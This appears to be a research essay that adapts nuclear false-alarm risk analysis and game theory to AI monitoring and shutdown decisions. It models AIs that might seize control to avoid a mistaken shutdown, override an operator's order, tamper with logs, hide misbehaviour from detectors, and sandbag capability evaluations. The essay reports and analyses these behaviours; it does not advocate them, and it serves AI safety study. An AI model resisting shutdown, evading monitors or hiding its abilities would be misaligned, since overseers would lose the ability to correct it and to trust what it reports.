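There is almost no data on whether a leader would fire. For a crisis, the model treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For calm periods, it relies on a single case, Yeltsin's decision not to fire in 1995, which gives an average chance of one in three that a leader would fire.

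Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the inputs from these ranges. The mean result was a 2% chance of inadvertent nuclear war per year and the median was 0.9%, with 90% of results between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times, the mean fell to 1%. Crises therefore account for about half the risk, although on these inputs the two countries would spend an average of only 14 hours a year in one. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, giving leaders more time to check an alarm, the median fell from 0.9% to 0.3%.

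A fault tree contains only causes that somebody thought of. The nuclear-risk analyst Scouras points out that many real close calls had causes nobody had anticipated, such as the Norwegian rocket, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that missing causes may make their total too low. They could test that total only weakly, because 37 years without such a war rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 8%.

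Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* puts the risk of nuclear war from all causes at around 1% a year, to the nearest power of ten. At that rate, there is a 57% chance of a nuclear war before a child born today turns 85. In a separate note, he calls 10% a year almost surely too high. The match with the 0.9% median is weaker evidence than it looks, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman's earlier work.

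Forecasters' estimates are well below the model's mean of 2% a year, even though they include deliberate war and so ought to be higher than an estimate for false alarms alone. According to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the median expert in one study saw a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2045. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, put it at 1%. Spread over about twenty years, these come to roughly 0.25% and 0.05% a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which ran a pilot study of such forecasts, treats the amount of disagreement as a rough guide to how uncertain they are. By that standard, the 40-fold difference between the model's mean and the superforecasters' estimate indicates a lot of uncertainty, even though people have studied the danger for decades.

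### What a near miss proves

Part of the disagreement is about whether the false alarms show that the system is dangerous or that it is safe. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, summarised in PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a major accident is almost inevitable in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, whatever safety measures people add. In a tightly coupled system, one step leads to the next with little slack to intervene.

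Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Its publisher, Princeton University Press, presents the book as a challenge to optimism about the weapons' safety. In the conclusion, quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* (2016), Sagan writes that the armed forces had "less success than we knew" in controlling the weapons, but more than anyone should have expected. He attributes the problems to inherent limits on how safe any organisation can be, not to incompetence.

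Researchers in a rival school study organisations that run dangerous technology for years with few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists what these researchers credit, including independent channels of communication, authority for the people closest to the danger, and learning from near misses. The National Security Archive reports that Harold Brown took a similar view, telling Carter to be prepared for another false alert but saying that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful. In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, a safety engineer gives most of the credit to very conservative design.

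Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* argues instead that the world has been lucky, because individuals several times prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. This is a serious objection to the optimists. If disobedience kept a system safe, its designers can't rely on the next person to disobey too.

Each near miss is evidence both that the system produces false alarms and that its safeguards can stop them, so counting near misses alone can't settle how likely a disaster is. Barrett and colleagues use a formula that accounts for both. If the safeguards have stopped all n alarms so far, and every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the estimated chance that the next alarm gets through is 1/(n + 2). Over T years, the estimated rate of disasters is (n/T) × 1/(n + 2). Four alarms in 37 years give 1.8% a year, and forty give 2.6%, so ten times as many near misses raise the estimate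 by less than half.

We can learn more from how close each false alarm came to causing war. Hellman compares each year of the nuclear age to a coin toss in which heads means war. Every toss so far has landed tails, but a toss is more worrying if the coin wobbles on its edge before falling. Similarly, Concorde had no fatal crashes until July 2000, but its tyres had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners. More than 10% of those failures had punctured a fuel tank, which is how the fatal accident began.

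The estimated odds also depend on which warning signs analysts count. Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, describes a 1990 study for NASA that took account of heat-shield tiles technicians had found to be badly glued. It estimated a one-in-1,000 chance per flight of losing the space shuttle because of its tiles. A contractor later counted only the one tile that had come off in 68 flights, and the estimate fell to one in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, it went back to about one in 1,000. Similarly, an AI company that counts only successful escapes by its models will have no data. Counting every time a model tampers with its logs would give the company some, but it would have to guess how close each incident came to a takeover.

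### Only survivors count near misses

A record kept only by survivors can badly mislead. Suppose 2,000 planets each have ten nuclear false alarms. On half of them, each alarm has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills everyone, and on the other half the chance is 30%. About 904 of the safer planets and 28 of the more dangerous ones survive all ten alarms. Historians on every surviving planet find the same record of ten false alarms and no wars. If they estimate the danger by dividing wars by alarms, they all get zero, which is far too low on the 28 dangerous planets.

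A visitor who landed on a randomly chosen surviving planet could still conclude, with 97% confidence, that it was one of the safer ones. Philosophers disagree about whether the planet's inhabitants can reason the same way, since they could not have observed their own extinction. If they can't, the 37 years without a war are weaker evidence of safety than the 8% ceiling suggests.

Other gaps in the record have more ordinary causes. NORAD has not published its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. Paté-Cornell notes that when people act on a warning in time, the incident rarely becomes public, so failures are easier to count than successes. Records of AI takeover attempts are most likely to omit those that no detector caught.

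### Bayes' rule for one alarm

Analysts judge a particular alarm using Bayes' rule, which shows how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck applied it to nuclear warning in 1995. Their *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats probability as a degree of belief, so it can apply to events that have never happened. *What Are the Odds* (2013) treats the probability of nuclear war the same way, because ordinary statistical methods need far more data than exist.

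Let p be the chance of a real takeover attempt in a given month, before anyone looks at a detector. This is called the prior. Let d be the share of real attempts that the detector catches, and f the share of quiet months in which it raises a false alarm. The chance of a month with both an attempt and an alarm is p × d, and the chance of a quiet month with a false alarm is (1 − p) × f. Every alarm belongs to one of these groups, so the chance that an alarm is real is

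P = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

In a hypothetical example, a real attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given month, and a detector catches 95% of attempts and raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet months. Over a million months, there would be 100 attempts, and the detector would catch 95 of them. The other 999,900 months would produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 0.94% of the 10,094 alarms would be real, because attempts are so rare. The detector is still useful, since an attempt is about 94 times as likely in a month with an alarm as in an average month.

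The absence of an alarm is also evidence. In this example, a month without one reduces the chance of an attempt to about 1 in 200,000, if the AI cannot switch off the detector. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) shows how people can misread silence. On 26 November 1941, American naval intelligence believed that Japan's aircraft carriers were in home waters. It intercepted no more radio signals from them before the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December, and some analysts reported that nothing indicated the fleet had left. But American officers had already written that a force attacking Hawaii would try hard to avoid detection. Silence was therefore more likely if the carriers were heading for Hawaii than if they were still in home waters, so it should have made the analysts more worried.

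Barrett and colleagues report in their appendix that, during a nuclear crisis, NORAD was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. Whether that was wise depends on how often sensors fail by accident. An AI company whose monitor stops working would also need to know how often that happens by accident.

### When two detectors agree

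Suppose the company adds a second detector with the same error rates, and that the two detectors' errors are independent. Together, they would both flag about 90 of the 100 attempts, but would both raise a false alarm in only about 100 of the 999,900 quiet months. When both sound an alarm, there is a 47% chance that the threat is real.

That improvement depends almost entirely on the two detectors' false alarms being independent. If half of the first detector's false alarms also set off the second, both would go off in about 5,000 quiet months instead of 100. The chance of a real attempt when both went off would then be only 1.8%, less than twice the figure for one detector alone.

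Detectors for AI could easily share causes of error. In the freight example, the contractor's backup might set off a network monitor, a program that scans the access logs, and another AI that reads both. Three alarms would look like strong confirmation, but they would all come from the same backup. American command posts had a partly similar problem in 1980, when the same faulty equipment at NORAD sent false data to several of them.

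Blum and Paté-Cornell treat sources that depend on one another as a single source. When new information changes their opinion of a source, they reassess everything it reported earlier. A company that found its AI had been editing the access logs would likewise have to reassess every conclusion it had drawn from those logs.

### How likely must the threat be before a shutdown makes sense?

A 1% chance of a takeover may be enough to justify a shutdown, or may not, depending on the cost of each mistake. Let F be the loss from a needless shutdown, M the loss from ignoring a real threat, and P the chance that the threat is real. Shutting down leads to an expected loss of (1 − P) × F, because it is a mistake only if there was no threat. Leaving the AI running leads to an expected loss of P × M. Shutting down is better when PM > (1 − P)F, which rearranges to

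P > F / (F + M).

If ignoring a real threat would be 100 times as bad as a needless shutdown, a shutdown is justified when the probability of a real threat exceeds 1/101, or about 0.99%. The single alarm in the example gives a probability of 0.94%, just below that threshold. Alarms from two detectors with shared errors raise it to 1.8%, which justifies a shutdown, although about 98% of such shutdowns would be needless.

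This simple version assumes that a shutdown always works and adds no loss if the threat is real. Blum and Paté-Cornell count the loss from responding whether or not the alarm is true, which would move the threshold only to 1%. They also let the analyst wait for another signal, as long as there is still time for the response to work. A response that causes less loss needs less evidence. If a temporary pause would stop a takeover just as well with a tenth of the loss, it makes sense when the probability that the alarm is real is above 0.1%, and a single alarm would be enough to justify it. The calculation leaves out how the AI would react to knowing the threshold.

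Choosing F and M requires a value judgement, as Paté-Cornell says of every warning system. If M is more than about 10,000 times F, the line falls below the prior of 1 in 10,000, and the rule would have the AI shut down before any alarm has sounded. Someone who thinks a takeover could kill everyone might accept those numbers, and would then have a reason not to run the AI at all. Better detectors would change this only if the absence of an alarm were strong enough evidence of safety to bring the risk below the line.

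### A prior that nobody knows

The table keeps the same detectors and changes only the prior.

| Chance of a real attempt in a month | One alarm | Two alarms, shared errors | Two alarms, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 65% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 15% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 1.8% | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.095% | 0.18% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0095% | 0.018% | 0.89% |

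With a threshold of 0.99%, a single alarm would justify a shutdown if the prior were 1 in 9,000 but not if it were 1 in 10,000. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI takeover attempt that precisely. The decision is much less sensitive to the prior after two independent alarms, which justify a shutdown in every row of the table except the last.

Waiting for data would take too long. If an AI has run for three years without attempting a takeover, the method behind the 37-year test rules out only a monthly risk above 8%. Ruling out a monthly risk above 1 in 10,000 would take about 2,500 years. A company could collect data faster by running thousands of copies, but copies of the same model in similar conditions might all behave well until the same opportunity appeared. A new model would also make much of the old record irrelevant.

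Expert judgement has to fill the gap, and even a well-understood opponent requires a lot of it. To model the Japanese fleet's movements, Blum and Paté-Cornell would have needed about 776 probability judgements. They replaced most of these with a formula that assumed a fleet tends to move towards its target. They also knew how fast ships could travel, but analysts have no comparable limits for an AI. An AI might also choose when to act, which the rule with a fixed monthly prior does not account for. For example, an AI that wanted to escape could wait for a night when engineers were expecting large data transfers. Barrett and colleagues make a similar simplification when they assume that terrorists would not time an attack to coincide with a crisis between the United States and Russia.

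When the prior is uncertain, the right figure to use is the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a company thinks the monthly chance of a real attempt is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The average is about 1 in 2,000, which makes the chance that an alarm is real 4.6%, well over the threshold for a shutdown. The higher value dominates the average because it would produce nearly all of the real attempts. If the company instead chose a middle figure of 1 in 10,000, it would wrongly conclude that a single alarm does not justify a shutdown.

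This gives pessimists a lot of influence over the decision, even if few people share their view. But anyone can invent a frightening prior, and a company that gave weight to every one would keep shutting down harmless systems. The best available defence is evidence strong enough that a wide range of priors leads to the same decision, which mostly means finding detectors that err for different reasons.

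### The cry-wolf effect

People also learn from the alarms they have seen. A company that monitors 200 separate AI systems with the detector in the example should expect two false alarms a month and one real attempt about every four years. Its staff would deal with around a hundred false alarms between real attempts. They would be right to think any given alarm is probably false, but they might then stop checking, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

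Paté-Cornell gives the example of a smoke alarm so sensitive that people switch it off. A false alert can also weaken the response to the next one, so she argues that a model of a warning system should include how people will respond given its past record. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attempts, but the company's staff act on only 60% of its alarms. They would stop 57% of attempts. If a less sensitive detector caught 80% but produced a tenth as many false alarms, and staff acted on 90% of its warnings, they would stop 72%. These response rates are invented, but they show how a more sensitive detector can lead staff to stop fewer attempts. A missed attack also damages trust in a detector, so a company cannot preserve that trust just by reducing the number of alarms.

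People can also trust a machine too much. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, describes automation bias, the tendency to let an automated system replace one's own checking. People are slow to trust such systems at first, but as the systems become more reliable, people may follow them even when other evidence suggests the machine is wrong. Adding a human reviewer does not reliably help, because people who share a task with a machine or with one another tend to put in less effort. Two engineers who must both approve a shutdown may each assume the other has looked at the evidence, so their agreement may be worth little more than one opinion.

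## Why fear of a mistaken shutdown could lead an AI to strike first

Whether an AI attempts a takeover may depend on how it expects people to respond to the risk that it will. If it expects them to shut it down, it may act first to prevent that, and people who foresee this have a reason to shut it down sooner. People who estimate the likelihood of a takeover attempt usually don't account for this feedback.

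In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) examined the same problem between nuclear powers. A small chance of a surprise attack might grow through what he called a "multiplier" effect, as each side comes to fear the other's fear of attack. Schelling asked whether this could happen to two rational players who understood this danger.

To illustrate the multiplier with invented numbers, suppose each side has a 5% chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and each percentage point of fear about the other side adds 0.6 points to that chance. Fear of the other side's 5% raises each side's chance to 8%. Each side can work out that the other's chance has also risen to 8%, which raises its own to 9.8%. As this reasoning repeats, each side's chance settles at 12.5%. If each point of fear added 0.9 points instead, it would settle at 50%, although neither side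 had become more hostile.

The fear can also begin with a mistake. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) argues that governments have to decide on incomplete evidence and ambiguous warnings, so nobody can rule out that one will act irrevocably on a false alarm.

### When each side's choice depends on what it expects

Goldstein uses a simple game to show how a limited war between humans and AIs might become total. If both sides keep the war limited, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side escalates, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. This is an assurance game: both sides do best if neither escalates, but each prefers to escalate if it expects the other to. The same reasoning applies to deciding whether to start a fight.

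If a side expects the other to hold back, it does better by holding back too, which yields 0.4 rather than 0.3. If it expects the other to escalate, it does better by escalating, which yields 0.1 rather than 0. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and total war. In each, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

Let q be the chance that the other side escalates. Escalating is worth 0.1q + 0.3(1 − q) on average, and holding back is worth 0.4(1 − q). Escalating is better when

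0.1q + 0.3(1 − q) > 0.4(1 − q),

which simplifies to q > 1/2. A side escalates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so.

A false alarm can raise an AI's estimate of the chance of attack above that threshold. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 10% chance that its operators are about to attack, and then detects a signal that is 20 times as likely during an attack as at other times. By Bayes' rule, its estimate rises to 69%, and it escalates. If it had started from 1%, the same signal would have raised its estimate to only 17%, and it would have held back. A false alarm could therefore start a war when tensions are already high, even if neither side's goals have changed.

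The game also limits Schelling's multiplier. If both sides know all the payoffs, a 5% fear has no effect, because no fear below 50% changes either side's choice. For fear to build up gradually, each side must be unsure how much provocation the other can take. Humans and an AI would probably be very unsure of this, because they would have no history of conflict.

Once a war has escalated, the two sides can return to restraint only if both expect it at the same time. Goldstein argues that conspicuous stopping places, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons, help human enemies do this. These work best when each side has something similar to lose, but an AI may have no civilians to protect, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein considers a remedy adapted from the physicist Leo Szilard, in which a published list matches each human city to a cluster of computers.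 The list would give both sides a way to answer in kind, but it might also give an AI reason to question people's intentions.

### When each side would attack anyway

Salib and Goldstein start from a bleaker game, the prisoner's dilemma. Each side can either attack, which means trying to disable the other side permanently, or ignore the other side. The payoffs are in arbitrary units, so only their order within each game matters for the comparison.

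| Outcome for one side | Goldstein: assurance game | Salib and Goldstein: prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.4 | 3,000 |
| It attacks alone | 0.3 | 5,000 |
| Both attack | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| It holds back and the other attacks | 0 | 0 |

The important difference is in the first two rows. In the prisoner's dilemma, attacking a peaceful opponent yields 5,000, while leaving it alone yields 3,000. Attacking is also better against an opponent that attacks, because it yields 1,000 instead of nothing. Each side therefore attacks regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

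False alarms change nothing in this game, except perhaps the timing, because a side that would attack anyway doesn't need an alarm. Even proof that the other side was peaceful would not stop it, so better sensors and a hotline would not help.

Whether humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on whether a side does better by destroying a peaceful opponent than by leaving it alone. Salib and Goldstein assume that it does, because the winner gets resources the loser would have used. They also assume that attackers have an advantage over defenders, and that each side would try to finish the other off to avoid a counterattack. They acknowledge that an assurance game is also a possible model, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The prisoner's dilemma is a reasonable worst case to plan for, but the numbers in their table are not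 evidence that humans and AIs would be in one. If a war destroyed so much that a lone attacker got only 2,500, the same table would describe an assurance game, and a side would attack if it thought the chance of being attacked was more than one in three.

The two sides may not face the same incentives. A software company routinely retires old products, and deleting a somewhat misaligned model frees its servers for a better one. The company may therefore gain from a shutdown even if it is sure that the AI is peaceful. Even an AI that prefers peace then has good reason to expect an attack, and its alarm is not false. Conflict results even if only one side has the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma.

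### Trade as a way out

Salib and Goldstein think a law against shutting down AIs would be too fragile a remedy. In their model of such a law, people may still make the AI work for them, but they must treat it well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to it, compared with 1,000 for fighting. People keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so both sides accept the arrangement. But if a lone attack had originally been worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work. Giving the AI the 1,000 it needs would leave people with 2,999, so they would do better to leave it alone, which would expose them to attack. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because every improvement in its treatment leaves people with less.

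Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and an AI could then make small bargains that ordinary courts can enforce, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. A peace treaty alone would not be enough, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each bargain is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 bargains each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking at the start. They also cite evidence from human conflicts, including a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

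This removes the prisoner's dilemma but leaves an assurance game, as Salib and Goldstein point out. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, so false alarms matter again. How much they matter depends on the value of trade. If a lifetime of trade is worth 5,001 to each side, which is barely more than war is worth, a side should attack when it sees just a 0.1% chance that the other will. If trade is worth 10,000, that chance must exceed 83%.

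The calculation also assumes that trade continues for long enough. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which gives less weight to later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade. That is true only if the discounting is very slight. Suppose each round carries a chance r that a false alarm leads people to delete the AI, which ends the trade. The trade is then worth 3/r on average, however long the parties hoped to continue. This exceeds 5,000 only if r is below 0.06%, so even one needless shutdown per thousand rounds would be too many. The threshold depends on invented payoffs, but the difficulty is general, because future gains from trade give an AI no reason to hold back if it doesn't expect to survive to receive them.

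Salib and Goldstein take seriously the further objection that an AI with property could grow rich, buy more computing power and become too strong for people to resist. It might then attack with a much better chance of winning. They answer that without rights the conflict would come at once, so at worst the rights delay it. They add that the law could make the rights conditional on the AI not building up its means of harming people. The first answer holds only if humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they are instead in an assurance game, they might have kept the peace without the rights, and the AI's growing wealth would give people a new reason to strike while they still could.

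Trade also has to remain worthwhile for the AI. Salib and Goldstein say that depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, which people don't need to survive, it can gain by paying people to do work that would otherwise tie up its chips. If it is short of energy, which people also need, it might do better to take theirs.

### How needless shutdowns add up

Saklakov looks only at the AI's decision. The AI earns a reward of 1 in every time step that it runs. It discounts the future by a factor g, so a reward one step away is worth g times as much as one now, a reward two steps away g² times as much, and so on. If it cooperates, people shut it down for good with probability p in each step. It can instead seize control, which takes C off its reward once and prevents anyone from ever shutting it down. It has no built-in reluctance to harm people.

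The chance that a cooperative AI is still running after t steps is (1 − p)^t. Adding up its discounted rewards gives a total value of 1/(1 − g(1 − p)). An AI that takes over loses the current step's reward and pays C, but then earns 1 in every later step, which is worth g/(1 − g) − C. Takeover is better when

C < g/(1 − g) − 1/(1 − g(1 − p)).

Since p applies to an AI that is cooperating, it works as a rate of needless shutdown. The table shows its effect for a patient AI (g = 0.99), with values and costs measured in units of one step's reward. The last column includes the possibility, which Saklakov leaves out, that a takeover fails and the AI is left with nothing.

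| Needless shutdowns per step | Value of cooperating | Takeover pays if it costs less than | Chance of success needed if takeover is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 | 92% |
| 1% | 50.3 | 48.75 | 51% |
| 5% | 16.8 | 82.2 | 17% |

Low shutdown rates have large effects because the risk accumulates. At 1% per step, the AI has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 steps, and cooperating is worth about half as much as it would be with no shutdowns. Patience matters just as much. With g = 0.9, an AI facing the same 1% risk would not gain from a takeover, even if the takeover involved no losses, because it cares little about the future rewards that a shutdown might take away.

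In the earlier example, a detector raises a false alarm in 1% of quiet months. If the company deleted the AI after every alarm, and each step were a month, a patient AI would give up four years' worth of reward to escape. If the company acted only when two independent detectors agreed, false alarms would fall to 0.01% of quiet months, and by the same formula the AI would not gain from a takeover even if it had to give up no reward to carry it out.

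The result depends on two weak assumptions. One is that takeover always succeeds, when a moderately powerful AI might well fail. The last column shows the effect of a 50% risk of failure. That risk removes the motive for takeover when the rate of needless shutdown is 1%, but not when it is 5%, because the AI then has so little to lose by trying.

The other weak assumption is that p does not depend on how the AI behaves. Real operators would presumably be more likely to shut down an AI that had been tampering with its logs. If good behaviour lowers the risk, the AI has a safer way to protect itself than taking over. Schelling imagined threatening an enemy with a roulette wheel that might set off a war on any given day. The wheel would keep spinning until the enemy complied, which gave the enemy a reason to comply. In Saklakov's model, the AI can stop the wheel only by taking over. A shutdown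 policy with many false alarms comes close to this, even if it was meant as a deterrent.

The rate of needless shutdown can also determine which game the two sides are playing. Suppose the AI would lose 30 steps' worth of reward by taking over. At a rate of 0.1%, it prefers to cooperate if people leave it alone, as in an assurance game. At 1%, it prefers to take over even if people intend to trust it. Saklakov proves that no stable peace exists once the AI would lose nothing by taking over, because people who know this will try to shut it down first. The proof assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, so it leaves out misunderstandings. It also holds the AI's incentive fixed, though Saklakov notes that an AI expecting an imminent attack would in effect face a higher shutdown rate. If the AI took a single false alarm as evidence of what its operators were like, that alarm could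 then have the same result as a long record of needless shutdowns.

### An AI that wants what its overseers want

Saklakov represents a fully aligned AI as one for which takeover carries an enormous penalty, so it accepts any shutdown, even a mistaken one. But an AI could share people's goals and still resist a shutdown because it thinks being shut down would be bad for people.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this situation with a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure whether a certain action would help. The robot can act at once, which bypasses the human and may mean disabling the off-switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows whether the action is good but has no direct way to tell the robot.

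Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. A human who never makes mistakes would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Because the robot is unsure whether the action is good, it does better to leave the switch alone, even if nobody threatens it.

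Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, work out the value of waiting for a human who errs. In this example it is

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

Waiting is worth more than 4, the value of acting at once, only if the human's error rate, e, is below one third. If the robot is instead 98% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so it waits only if the human errs less than 3.9% of the time.

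A more confident robot therefore tolerates fewer human mistakes, even though its goals have not changed. But the robot may be overconfident. If it is 98% sure it is right when the true probability is 80%, and the human errs 10% of the time, it will act at once for an average payoff of 4, when waiting would have given 6.8.

Needless shutdowns, in which a human switches off a robot whose action was good, weaken the robot's reason to wait for the human more than missed warnings do, in which the human allows a bad action. If the human's only errors are missed warnings, a robot that is 98% sure its action is good still gains by waiting, unless the human never catches a bad action. If the only errors are needless shutdowns, the same robot stops waiting once more than about 4% of good actions end in a shutdown. For the robot, an overseer who often stops good actions may therefore be worse than no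 overseer.

The fixed error rate simplifies the arithmetic but is not very realistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which would make waiting more attractive for the most important decisions. Their assumption seems reasonable for a choice between products but less so for an alarm at night, when the stakes are high and people have little time to think.

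Designers could make the robot less certain about what the human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is only partly rational, a robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it has some of this uncertainty. But Wängberg and colleagues describe the earlier work as finding that a robot with too much uncertainty keeps asking for permission and is too inefficient to be useful. An AI that learns about people as it works will also tend to become more certain over time, so the doubt that kept it cautious at first may not last.

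### When the AI knows something its overseer does not

In the original game, the human knows whether the AI's action is good. Overseers of a real AI will often know less than the AI about what it is doing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) models a human and an AI that each see only part of the situation. It proves that the AI may then have reason to disable its off-switch, even if it shares the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational.

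In a variant of the freight story, a monitor reports that several terabytes are leaving the building. To the duty manager, the transfer is equally likely to be a routine backup worth +10 or a theft worth −20. Its expected value is −5, so a rational manager stops it. Suppose the AI, unlike the one in the original story, has seen the contractor's work order and knows that the transfer is a backup. If it waits for the manager's decision, the result is 0. If it blocks the manager and lets the transfer finish, the result is +10. The manager has reasoned correctly and the AI wants exactly what the manager wants, but overriding the order still gives a better result by the manager's own standards.

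Garber and colleagues show that an AI in their game always defers to a human who is better informed than it is, and never to one who is less informed. But they also find that when each side has information the other lacks, telling the human more, or the AI less, does not always make the AI more willing to defer. Sending the manager more data is therefore not a dependable fix, although in this case a copy of the work order would be enough if the manager could tell that the AI had not forged it.

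Without that, the manager sees only that an AI suspected of stealing data has overridden an order to stop, as a misaligned AI copying itself out would have done. In Goldstein's game, that could easily raise the manager's estimate of the probability of an attack above one half, and the next order would be to shut the AI down.

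## How sensitive a shutdown trigger should be

A more sensitive shutdown trigger catches more misbehaviour, which might strengthen deterrence, but it also shuts down well-behaved AIs more often. These false shutdowns give an AI a motive to take over, as in Saklakov's model, and can also weaken the threat of shutdown.

### How much difference misbehaving makes

Suppose an AI could gain G, judged by its own goals, by doing something forbidden, such as copying itself to an outside server. It keeps this gain even if people then shut it down, which costs it L. The trigger fires with probability q if the AI misbehaves and with probability f if it doesn't. On average, misbehaving is worth G − qL. Behaving is worth −fL, because false alarms sometimes shut down a well-behaved AI. The AI has no reason to misbehave if −fL ≥ G − qL, which rearranges to

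(q − f)L ≥ G.

Deterrence depends on q − f, the amount by which misbehaving raises the AI's risk of shutdown. If the risk is the same whether or not it misbehaves, no penalty, however severe, can deter it. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) derives the same condition in a model of cyberattacks between states, where the attacker compares its gain with how much an attack would raise the probability of retaliation.

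A cautious trigger might catch 60% of misbehaviour and fire on 1% of good behaviour (q = 0.60, f = 0.01), while a jumpy one catches 95% but fires on 40% of good behaviour (q = 0.95, f = 0.40). Misbehaving adds 0.59L to the AI's expected penalty under the cautious trigger and 0.55L under the jumpy one. The jumpy trigger misses far fewer attempts, but it deters slightly less and punishes good behaviour forty times as often. If L is 100 and G is 30, an AI that behaves under the jumpy trigger loses 40 on average. An AI that misbehaves under the cautious trigger has an average net loss of 30, because it loses 60 and gains 30.

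A setting between these extremes often deters most strongly. Making a trigger more sensitive strengthens deterrence as long as each step adds more to q than to f. A middle setting that caught 85% of misbehaviour and fired on 10% of good behaviour would give a penalty of 0.75L. But an operator may not need the strongest deterrent. With G = 30 and L = 100, any gap between q and f of at least 0.30 is enough, so the cautious trigger already deters more than it needs to. Extra sensitivity is useful mainly against AIs that no threat would deter, because people have to catch those.

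### What the AI can change

The condition treats q, f and L as fixed, but all three depend partly on the AI. L depends on what the AI wants. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the usual arguments for expecting AIs to resist shutdown need substantial further assumptions and evidence. If an AI doesn't mind being off, L is zero and the threat has no effect on it, though it also has no motive to resist.

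L could also be close to zero because people can no longer impose it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) makes this point about an AI that has escaped human control and secured its own computers and energy. The change could be gradual. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) argues that the penalty people can impose matters only relative to what the AI can produce, so it shrinks in relative terms if the AI's capability grows faster than the penalty does. If G rose from 30 to 60 while L stayed at 100, neither the cautious nor the jumpy trigger would deter the AI.

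An AI can also lower q by hiding what it does. Criminologists use the term restrictive deterrence for offenders who respond to punishment by changing how they offend rather than stopping. *Deviant Machines* (2026) finds two parallels in AI training, one of which is Anthropic's finding that grading pressure on a model's written reasoning had made that line of models harder to monitor. In the example, an AI that learned to hide half of its detectable misbehaviour would cut q from 0.60 to 0.30. The expected penalty would fall to 29, just below the AI's gain of 30.

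A trigger that responds to capability has a different flaw, which is that a capable AI can't avoid it by behaving well. Mohseni models people who would halt a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was. Let V be the value to the AI of continuing to run, and η the probability that an evaluation exposes an AI that is hiding its abilities. If highly capable AIs are not too common and each loses less than (1 − η)V by hiding, all of them hide, including the aligned ones. For example, with V = 100 and evaluations that expose 70% of hiding, an AI would give up as much as 30 to appear weaker. The evaluations then no longer reveal capability, and catching an AI hiding its abilities is not evidence that it is misaligned.

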